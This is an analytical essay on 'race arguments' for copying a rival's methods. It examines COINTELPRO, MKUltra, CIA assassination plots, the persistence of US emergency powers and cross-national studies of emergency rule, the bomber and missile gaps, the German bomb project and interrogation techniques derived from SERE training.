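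After the urban riots of 1967, the FBI started a programme against what it called "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups". The first list of targets included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to non-violence. George Moore, who ran the section in charge, could not satisfactorily explain its inclusion and said his section had "inherited" it from the earlier search for Communists. In March 1968 FBI headquarters told its offices to prevent the rise of a black "messiah" and named King as one possible candidate if he gave up non-violence.

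The last programme, against the "New Left", began later in 1968. The first, twelve years earlier, had targeted a party with a record of helping Soviet spies. No one at the FBI could define "New Left" except as "more or less an attitude". The FBI targeted two students who had offended an official's sense of decency by defending the use of a four-letter word at a free speech demonstration, although the FBI itself noted that the New Left did not seem to have inspired the event.

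More than half of the approved actions fell under the Communist Party programme, but after 1960 that programme included many people outside the party, so this does not show that half were aimed at Soviet agents. Of the more than 1,000 documents that burglars took from a Pennsylvania FBI office in 1971, HeinOnline (2026) counts only two on white nationalist groups. Most dealt with largely non-violent left-wing and antiwar groups. The office was small and near several colleges, so its files are not a fair sample of the whole FBI's.

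Some of the actions were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators. Others could have killed people. The FBI sent a Chicago gang leader an anonymous letter claiming that the Black Panthers planned to have him shot, hoping he would retaliate. It also falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. Asked whether luck or planning explained why, as far as he knew, no one had died from this, Moore answered that "it just happened that way". Agents wrote to husbands and wives to break up their marriages. They sent King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

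### Why no one stopped it

FBI officials told the committee that they began COINTELPRO because the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute Communists. This is a race argument, with the court's rulings as the restraint. But the main ruling that narrowed the law against advocating revolution, *Yates v. United States*, came in June 1957, ten months after Hoover approved the programme. The court had ruled against the government in other Communist cases in 1956, so the officials may have expected it. Still, their explanation is too simple, and it does not account for the harassment before 1956.

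Some of the pressure came from inside the FBI. Officials thought the first programme had succeeded, so they used the same methods whenever a new threat seemed as serious. Sullivan's division also gained staff and territory as it took on new targets, and the staff study suggests that "a certain amount of empire building" was involved. Each investigation gave agents private information about people, which they were then tempted to use. Moore thought the simplest explanation was that the FBI was full of "action-oriented" people who wanted to do something.

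The legal limits were weak as well. In 1941 Hoover told a House committee that Congress could stop or shrink his national defence work if the emergency ended. Congress passed a law for foreign intelligence in 1947, but the Church Committee noted that no similar charter replaced the wartime orders on domestic intelligence. Attorneys general seldom asked for details, and one testified that he could not have stopped the FBI anyway. Sullivan said he and his colleagues were "just naturally pragmatic", so he never heard one ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical.

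Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, coordinated a plan in 1970 to expand illegal domestic spying. By 1975 he saw the danger, and told the Church Committee that officials might start by watching people who planted bombs, then move on to people who carried picket signs, and then to anyone with a rival candidate's bumper sticker. The last of these had already happened under presidents of both parties. Johnson asked the FBI to check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and the FBI gave Nixon's White House political gossip from wiretaps.

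### MKUltra and a power the rival did not have

MKUltra was the CIA's research programme on controlling human behaviour, mainly with drugs. American airmen captured in the Korean War had confessed to germ warfare that had not happened, and many people in Washington thought the airmen's captors must have found a way to control minds. TheCollector's *Project MKUltra* describes an earlier sign of this fear, a forerunner called Project Bluebird, which the CIA authorised in 1950, before the confessions, partly to protect its own staff from whatever interrogation methods an enemy might have.

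On 10 April 1953, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, condemned Soviet "brain warfare" in a speech to Princeton alumni and remarked that the West had no human guinea pigs on whom to try such methods. The CIA already had a plan for such experiments, MKUltra, but sources disagree on whether Dulles had approved it yet. Princeton Special Collections' *The CIA's Quest for Mind Control* (2025) says he approved it shortly after the speech, but dates the approval to 3 April, a week before the speech. The CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA/TSD* also gives 3 April, while TheCollector and many other accounts give 13 April. Most likely, Richard Helms, then a senior officer in the CIA's covert branch, proposed the programme on 3 April and Dulles approved it ten days later.

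The programme grew to 149 subprojects, some at universities and hospitals whose staff did not know the CIA was paying. Its officers gave LSD to people without telling them. One was Frank Olson, an army scientist who fell to his death from a New York hotel window in November 1953, nine days after a CIA officer put the drug in his drink. Others were strangers CIA agents lured to apartments in San Francisco and New York.

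With MKUltra, the CIA was copying a capability that its rivals do not seem to have had. In 1956 two American doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, published a study of Soviet and Chinese interrogation based on work they had done for the agency. They found that the interrogators relied on isolation, lack of sleep, exhaustion and prolonged questioning, which police had used for centuries. They found no secret drug and no use of hypnosis. The CIA still continued MKUltra into the 1960s.

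We cannot fairly blame officials in 1953 for not knowing what Hinkle and Wolff reported in 1956. They had alarming evidence and a duty to protect captured Americans. But to fulfil that duty, the CIA needed to study how prisoners could resist interrogation, which it could have done with volunteers and the testimony of men returning from Korea. Drugging strangers could help only if the CIA wanted to use the drugs itself. The CIA's false belief that the Soviets had such a programme led it to run one, and it had less reason to stop because there was no real Soviet programme to compare its own with.

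### The assassination plots

The United States attempted assassination, a method the Soviet Union had already used. A KGB agent killed two Ukrainian exile leaders in Munich, in 1957 and 1959. In its *Findings and Conclusions* on American plots, the Church Committee reported that U.S. officials had tried to have two foreign leaders killed. In 1960 the CIA sent poison to the Congo to kill Patrice Lumumba, who had been its first prime minister. Between 1960 and 1965 the agency also tried several times to kill Fidel Castro in Cuba. It recruited gangsters and considered using poison cigars and an exploding seashell. Lumumba's Congolese enemies killed him without using the poison, and the efforts against Castro failed. The committee could not establish whether any president had approved the plots.

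The contest with Moscow led the CIA to believe that ordinary rules no longer applied, though it did not need the KGB's example to think of using poison. The Church Committee quoted the Doolittle report to illustrate this attitude. It also quoted a CIA official who, in recommending an agent for the Congo, praised the man's ability to "rationalize all actions" and carry out an immoral order "without pangs of conscience".

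The committee gave three reasons why the Cold War did not justify the plots, one of which was that these men had posed no imminent danger to the United States. Castro did pose a physical threat during the missile crisis of October 1962, but the attempts on his life had begun long before, and no policymaker proposed killing him during the crisis itself, when the danger was greatest. This is strong evidence that necessity did not drive the plots.

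The Church Committee's second reason was that Americans should not judge their actions "by the standards of totalitarians", since the difference in standards was "what the struggle is all about". This is its clearest statement of the problem with adopting a rival's practices, and it led to the rule in the *Epilogue* against adopting the enemy's tactics. The third reason, a practical one, was that such plots almost always become known and do the most damage to Americans' trust in their own government.

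Taken literally, the rule is too broad. Both sides used spies, codes and satellites, and the committee did not want the United States to give them up. Nor did it rule out helping rebels against a tyrant, because foreign governments had once helped the American revolutionaries. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to methods that damage the value they are meant to protect. The epilogue also called the plots "aberrations", which may be true of the assassination attempts. But five months later the committee wrote of a "consistent pattern" in domestic programmes, whose targets had spread from spies and violent criminals to law-abiding citizens.

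### How close was the resemblance?

The threat behind these programmes was real. Soviet agents had stolen atomic bomb secrets during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union kept sending spies to the United States. The number of Soviet officials in the country rose from 333 in 1961 to 1,079 in early 1975, and some of them were intelligence officers. The FBI had caught foreign agents, and the committee wanted it to remain able to do so.

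The Church Committee also credited some domestic intelligence with saving lives. Informants warned of a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and FBI files helped expose a plot to kill a visiting head of state. FBI officials thought their work against the Klan was especially effective, though the head of the COINTELPRO unit conceded that they might eventually have succeeded without the program's secret techniques. In 1974 the FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, said that doing less "would have been an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people". He accepted that substantial abuses had occurred, but held that the government might have to go beyond its usual role when there was an imminent threat to life.

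These successes mostly came from watching people who were planning violence. The broad programmes have a much poorer record. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it thought might try to overthrow the government, yet prosecutors had not charged anyone under the main laws against doing so since 1957. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that only about 2 percent of 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974 gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that these figures left out investigations of groups. The auditors replied that they had also sampled those files and found little warning of planned violence.

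Soviet repression was on a far larger scale than American repression. Stalin's police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone. Even the milder Soviet governments after Stalin imprisoned thousands of people for what they said or wrote, and confined some dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. American courts did imprison Communist leaders in the early 1950s, but after public trials with defence lawyers and appeals. COINTELPRO's targets could lose a job, a marriage or a friend, and a few nearly died, but they could still publish criticism of the government, sue it and vote against it.

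The committee wrote only that parts of the government had adopted tactics "occasionally reminiscent of the tactics of totalitarian regimes". The comparison fits COINTELPRO best. In January 1976 the East German secret police, the Stasi, issued a directive on breaking up opposition groups by spreading rumours, sending anonymous letters and making members suspect one another of being informers. The FBI had started doing all of this in the 1950s, so it cannot have copied the directive. Both services had little outside supervision, and both used these methods to harm people without putting them on trial.

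Secrecy also made the American programmes harder to oppose than earlier abuses. During the Second World War the government detained 120,000 Japanese Americans under a public order, which they could challenge in court. The targets of the FBI's COINTELPRO often did not know that the government was causing their troubles, and those who suspected it sounded paranoid. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, said at a hearing in 1975 that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and that he had assured them they were wrong.

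## What happens to wartime powers when the war ends?

People who make race arguments often promise that a departure from normal rules will last only as long as the danger. Wars are a better test of this promise than the Cold War, which lasted four decades and whose secret programmes rarely had an end date. Most wars end at a known time, so historians can check which powers governments then gave up.

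### Lincoln and habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. The American Constitution allows the government to suspend it during a rebellion or invasion. In April 1861, after opponents of the war had burned railway bridges near Baltimore, President Lincoln let the army suspend it between Washington and Philadelphia. In 1862 he extended the suspension to people anywhere in the country who were accused of disloyal acts such as obstructing the draft. Congress authorised suspension in 1863 for the length of the rebellion.

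Lincoln defended the arrests in a June 1863 letter to a group of New York Democrats. He made a race argument, claiming that the rebels had counted on the Constitution to restrain the government while they ignored it themselves. His critics feared that Americans would lose their rights for good. Lincoln replied that he found this as hard to believe as a man developing "so strong an appetite for emetics during temporary illness" that he kept taking them once he was well.

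Lincoln was largely right that his suspension of habeas corpus would not outlast the war. President Johnson restored habeas corpus in most of the North in December 1865 and declared the rebellion over in 1866. The army, which had made the arrests, shrank from about a million men to fewer than 60,000 within two years, so no large organisation still needed the power. But the army went on arresting civilians in the South, and in 1867 Congress put ten southern states under military command, which did not end in all of them until 1870.

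The arrests did a good deal of harm. In *The Fate of Liberty* (1991), the historian Mark Neely counted at least 14,000 civilians the army had arrested. He found that most were people such as smugglers, deserters and residents of the Confederacy, and relatively few were northern critics of the war.

The Confederacy suspended habeas corpus too, but its congress granted the power only for short periods. The last grant ran out in August 1864. President Jefferson Davis asked for another, but the Confederate senate refused, even though the South was losing the war. Davis's government lost the power before Lincoln's did because he needed a new vote to keep it.

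### Two laws from the First World War

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after entering the war. The act made it a crime to pass defence secrets to foreign governments and, in wartime, to deliberately obstruct recruitment or encourage disobedience in the armed forces. An amendment in May 1918, known as the Sedition Act, also banned "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, the flag or the armed forces in wartime. Prosecutors charged about 2,000 people under the two laws. The best known was the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who received ten years for a speech and won more than 900,000 votes for president in 1920 while in prison.

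The fighting stopped in November 1918, but the Sedition Act, a 1918 amendment to the Espionage Act, stayed in force for more than two years afterward. Attorney General Palmer wanted a peacetime version, which Congress rejected in 1920 after trade unions and newspaper publishers objected. In March 1921 Congress passed a resolution that ended most wartime powers, repealed the Sedition Act and restored the Espionage Act's original wording.

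Congress deliberately kept the older law, the Espionage Act. The government had a permanent use for a law against spying but not for one against insulting the flag, and the Espionage Act had no end date to force another debate. In 1953 Congress extended the clause on wartime speech until six months after the end of the emergency President Truman had declared for the Korean War. The armistice came that July, but no president ended Truman's emergency for another two decades.

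The uses of the Espionage Act have also expanded over a century. In 1971 the Nixon administration charged Daniel Ellsberg under it for copying a secret history of the Vietnam War, which he had given to newspapers. The Obama administration used it against more people for leaks to the press than all earlier administrations combined. In 2019 prosecutors applied it to Julian Assange, who had published secret documents but had never worked for the American government, and in 2024 he pleaded guilty to one charge. However, the Act targeted the theft of military secrets from the beginning, and some leakers did what it plainly forbids.

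### Emergencies that nobody closed

The 1921 resolution made an exception for the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that let the president control financial dealings with hostile countries. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933, when he closed the banks to stop a financial panic. There was no enemy, so Congress amended the law a few days later to cover any national emergency the president declared. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* traces today's emergency powers over trade and finance to this law and its expansion.

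The banks soon reopened, but Roosevelt's emergency remained in effect. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency (1973) reported that the country had been in a declared emergency since 9 March 1933 and that four were then in force. These were Roosevelt's, Truman's, and two that President Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The government had used Truman's emergency as the legal basis for its embargo on Cuba in 1963, ten years after the fighting in Korea stopped. Roosevelt's 1942 order for the wartime detention of Japanese Americans also outlasted the war, and President Ford did not formally end it until 1976.

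The committee, which Frank Church co-chaired, found 470 provisions of law that gave the president special powers in an emergency. It wrote that together they conferred "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". No president had tried to rule that way. The emergencies had lasted because they did not expire on their own and nobody had much reason to end them.

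The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to change this. After two years, it ended the powers that came from the old declarations, except for some economic controls that Congress handled separately. For new emergencies, it required the president to make a formal declaration, send it to Congress at once and publish it. Each emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Every six months, both houses were to consider a vote on ending it. They could end it by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not need the president's signature.

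### The act after *Chadha*

Congress lost the power to end emergencies by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, because of an immigration case. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives cancelled that permission by a vote of its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and giving the president the chance to veto it. In 1985 Congress replaced concurrent resolutions against emergencies with joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, a majority that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls "effectively insurmountable".

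In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared on the Mexican border to pay for a wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, of which Congress ended only the Covid-19 one.

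About 50 of those emergencies are still in force. Little (2025) put the number at around 40 in January 2025, and The Preamble counted 48 in March 2026 (*Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). The exact figure depends on whether one includes a few recent declarations for which the Brennan Center records no renewal. The count rose again in August, when Trump declared an emergency for the electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). He had declared one on the same subject in 2020, but nobody renewed it.

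The oldest US national emergency still in effect is the one President Carter declared in November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. Presidents have also kept renewing the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which lets the president call up reserve troops. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the reason given in the latest notice, that "the terrorist threat continues".

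The total makes most of these emergencies seem much more alarming than they are. Most support sanctions, such as freezing the assets of officials in Belarus or militia leaders in the Congo. Presidents have also ended just over 30 of the 91, including one for sanctions on South Africa that lasted from 1985 to 1991. The yearly deadline can also end an emergency that a president has lost interest in, as seems to have happened with the one for the 2009 influenza pandemic. In 2018 one of the emergencies over Iran lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late.

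The worry is that an emergency declared for one purpose can be used for others. Diamond counts nearly a hundred legal provisions that a president can use just by declaring an emergency. In his first year back in office, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the main sanctions law as any earlier president this century had issued in four or eight years. Diamond found these by searching presidential orders for the word "emergency", which is a crude method, but the difference is large. One of Trump's orders declared an energy emergency, which his officials have used to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while blocking wind farms. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that US presidents have too often treated such powers as unlimited.

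### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, a pattern he compared to a ratchet. During a crisis, people demand that the government do something, and officials prefer controls and conscription to taxes because taxes make the costs easier to see. By the time the crisis ends, some of the new agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, courts have approved the new powers, and the public is used to them. Higgs thought this change in public opinion mattered most because it made the next expansion easier.

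The Trading with the Enemy Act is good evidence that wartime powers can outlast a war, since Roosevelt could use it in 1933 only because Congress had kept it in force in 1921. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to struggling banks and companies from 1932, was modelled on the War Finance Corporation of 1918. Congress introduced income tax withholding from wages in 1943, partly to pay for the war, and it remains in place. The FBI also continued its domestic intelligence work after 1945 under wartime orders.

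But much of the wartime government did disappear after World War II. Truman ended press censorship the day after Japan's surrender was announced, and rationing was nearly over within months. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent in 1948. Spending fits a ratchet better after that, since it rose to about 20 percent during the Korean War and has not dropped below 16 percent since. However, the Cold War continued after the Korean armistice, and spending on pensions and health care later replaced much of the spending on arms.

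Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world, which is a difficulty for the view that crises are the main cause of government growth. Higgs could answer that he was writing about the United States and cared more about the scope of a government's authority than about its budget. This is reasonable, but authority is hard to measure, and it is easy to find one surviving power after any war. A fairer test would be to list every power a government took during a war and count how many it still had ten years later. The American record suggests that most would be gone, with some important exceptions.

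### What cross-national studies found

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020; revised in *Comparative Politics*, 2021) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. According to their Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney used ratings of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. They then matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

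A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk low. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent. The estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent, using the same number of countries and the same years.

It is harder to establish whether emergencies cause democratic decline. Countries in trouble declare more emergencies, and the trouble may damage their democracy whether or not they declare one. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil if they also faced an economic crisis. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency to make that easier. Statistical controls help only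 with differences that researchers can measure. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in the title of their 2019 paper, which likens emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness, though they thought that emergencies might also speed up the decline.

Natural disasters allow a better test, because a government cannot cause an earthquake. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared the effects of disasters in countries with different emergency constitutions, the rules on who can declare an emergency and what powers follow. They found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. However, countries do not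 adopt their constitutions at random, so those with strong executives may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier. The results also may not carry over to wars, which involve an enemy that makes its own decisions.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how quickly civil liberties and the quality of institutions returned to their earlier level across 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency, and in some countries it may never have happened. These findings contradict both the view that emergency powers always last and Lincoln's confidence that they never do.

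Governments also break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that countries with a strong rule of law have stricter rules, which a hurried government can more easily break.

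All these studies rely on formal declarations of emergency, so they can miss emergency rule that is never declared. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts such a country as free of emergencies will understate the harm that emergency rule does. But the essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics, and less through emergency powers. Broad emergency powers probably do some damage, but the size of the effect is unknown.

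### Which powers ended

The American cases suggest that a wartime power is more likely to end if the law granting it has an end date. In 1798, during a naval conflict with France, Congress passed a Sedition Act that would expire in March 1801. It also passed an Alien Enemies Act, which let the government detain and deport citizens of an enemy country and had no end date. In 1942, the government gained control over prices under a law that Congress had to keep renewing.

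| Power | Fixed end date | Did the crisis clearly end? | Organised opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act (1798) | Yes | Yes | Jefferson's party | Expired in 1801 |
| Alien Enemies Act (1798) | No | Yes | Few | Still in force |
| Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus | No, but tied to the rebellion | Yes | Northern Democrats | Ended in stages, 1865–66 |
| Espionage Act (1917) | No | Yes | Few, once Congress had dropped a clause on press censorship | Still in force |
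| Sedition Act (1918) | No, but limited to wartime | Yes | Unions, publishers, civil liberties groups | Repealed in 1921 |
| Price controls (1942) | Yes | Yes | Manufacturers and farmers | Mostly gone by the end of 1946 |
| Roosevelt's emergency (1933) | No | Gradually | Few | Open until the 1970s |
| Iran emergency (1979) | Yearly, but the president can renew it | Hostages freed in 1981 | Few | Still in force |

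Organised opposition best matches the outcomes in these eight cases, although they are well-known cases and not a fair sample. All four powers that ended soon after the crisis had strong opponents, and the four that lasted did not. A clear end to the crisis was not enough to end the Alien Enemies Act, which Trump used in 2025 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. A clear end probably still helps, because opponents can then argue that the reason for the power has gone. They can't easily do this in a contest without a surrender or a peace treaty, such as the Cold War or the campaign against terrorism.

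A fixed end date matters mainly because of who has to act when it arrives. In 1801 and in the Confederacy, the power ended unless a legislature voted to keep it, so its opponents only had to block a bill. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew his own powers by issuing a short notice, and opponents need two-thirds of both houses to stop him. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls this kind of imbalance an "exit problem" because constitutions typically detail how an emergency begins but do too little to settle how it ends. Even requiring a vote does not guarantee that a power will end, since Congress has renewed expiring surveillance laws many times.

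Governments can also end an emergency and keep its powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later. Just before the emergency ended, parliament passed an ordinary law that let officials restrict the movements of terrorism suspects and close places of worship. Those parts of the law were due to expire in 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021. Turkey's emergency, declared after a failed coup in 2016, also lasted two years. According to Lührmann and Rooney, the government used it to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. A few days after the emergency expired, parliament let the government keep dismissing public employees for three more years.

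## Was the rival ahead, and did copying it help?

A race argument includes two factual claims, that the rival has, or will soon gain, an advantage from some practice, and that adopting the practice would remove that advantage. Officials often have to judge both claims quickly and on thin evidence, but historians can check some of their judgements once archives open.

The best-documented cases are a biased sample. Most are American, and several are famous because something went wrong. Congress seldom investigates a threat estimate that proved right. These cases are good evidence of how such claims fail and what corrected them, but not of how often they fail.

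### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies could see so little of the Soviet air force that they paid close attention to its parades. At a display in 1955, Soviet pilots seem to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this made the ten look like at least twenty, and analysts who allowed for others under repair could assume a fleet of forty. In March 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, in service by mid-1959.

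The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would think it "mandatory" to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, and would build bombers to do it. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which they did. But the numbers had more influence in Washington than the warning, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

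Photographs from the U-2, a reconnaissance plane that cruised above the reach of Soviet fighters, corrected the error. The CIA began flying it over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and that month's photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons at any of them. This allowed Eisenhower to refuse Air Force requests for still more bombers, but he kept the source secret, so the public argument continued.

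The scare over missiles lasted longer. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reproduce a forecast of Soviet launchers that the American agencies approved in February 1960, along with the number that the Soviets actually had:

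| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest long-term estimates of Soviet launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. But in 1960 even they expected about 50 launchers by mid-1961, so self-interest explains why the services disagreed better than it explains why they all overestimated.

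The analysts' main difficulty was proving that a large Soviet missile force did not exist. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. A CIA analyst estimated that building a force of the expected size would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. The Air Force answered that the agencies were missing the evidence, and U-2 flights had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement.

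The officers who ran Operation CHAOS similarly could never rule out foreign backing for American protest. But missile launchers are large and stay in one place, so enough photographs could settle the question. In August 1960 the first successful satellite of the Corona programme brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

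In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force dissented, putting the current number at about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963. The same paper estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviet threat to America's allies was therefore as serious as the agencies had thought, though the ICBM threat to American cities was much smaller.

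The United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably by 1959. Meanwhile, it had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) holds that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression that Soviet rocketry made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own work, but its argument has merit. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Estimating intentions was the better method, but the resulting forecast was still far too high.

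Few rivalries involve anything as easy to count as launchers, and nobody can photograph the size of China's lag in AI, for example.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with a race argument that was reasonable at the time. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other scientists who had fled Europe feared a German bomb, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

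In 1942, the year the American project got under way, German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to be used in the war and kept their research small. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 the Allied scientific mission Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which contained no sign of a programme near success. The historian Houghton credits American intelligence with establishing in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. The American project continued, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

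Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, was already uneasy. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

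Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral doubts and left the decision to other people.

Those who stayed may have been right, because the war with Japan and the prospect of a Soviet bomb were both serious reasons to continue. But these were different arguments from the one that had persuaded many of them to join, and each needed its own evidence. By 1944 the project employed more than 100,000 people, and its leaders did not ask whether it should continue without a German rival. Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to ask. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of spying allegations against Rotblat. He conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted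 that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

American experts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton describes a consensus that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Discounting every warning about a rival by some fixed amount would therefore be unwise. The American project, which was meant to beat Germany, also helped the Soviets catch up, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed on details of the bomb's design.

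### Interrogation methods from Korea

Even when a rival's advantage is real, copying its methods may not help. The American interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001 is the most thoroughly investigated example. Some of the methods came from Chinese interrogators who had extracted false confessions from airmen captured in Korea. The American armed forces later used them in survival, evasion, resistance and escape (SERE) training, to prepare troops for capture by an enemy that ignored the Geneva Conventions. Instructors stripped and hooded students, kept them awake, made them hold painful positions and exposed them to loud music and extreme temperatures. Until the 2000s, instructors at the Navy's school also waterboarded some students, pouring water over their covered faces to produce a feeling of drowning.

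The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traces how American interrogators came to use these methods on prisoners:

- In December 2001 the Defense Department's lawyers asked the agency that oversaw SERE training for information on the "exploitation" of prisoners.
- In July 2002 they obtained a list of SERE techniques. A senior lawyer confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse engineer" them.
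- On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department approved a set of techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding.
- On 2 December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of a list of techniques that officers at the Guantánamo Bay prison had requested.
- At the end of that month two Navy instructors taught about 24 people at Guantánamo how to slap prisoners and put them in painful positions. They left behind a chart of the methods Chinese interrogators had used to get false confessions.

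Rumsfeld withdrew his approval in January 2003, after the Navy's chief lawyer warned that some of the techniques could amount to torture. By then the memorandum had reached Afghanistan, and versions of the Guantánamo techniques later spread to Iraq, where they were used on ordinary prisoners. This violated the Geneva Conventions, which the government had accepted as applying to that war.

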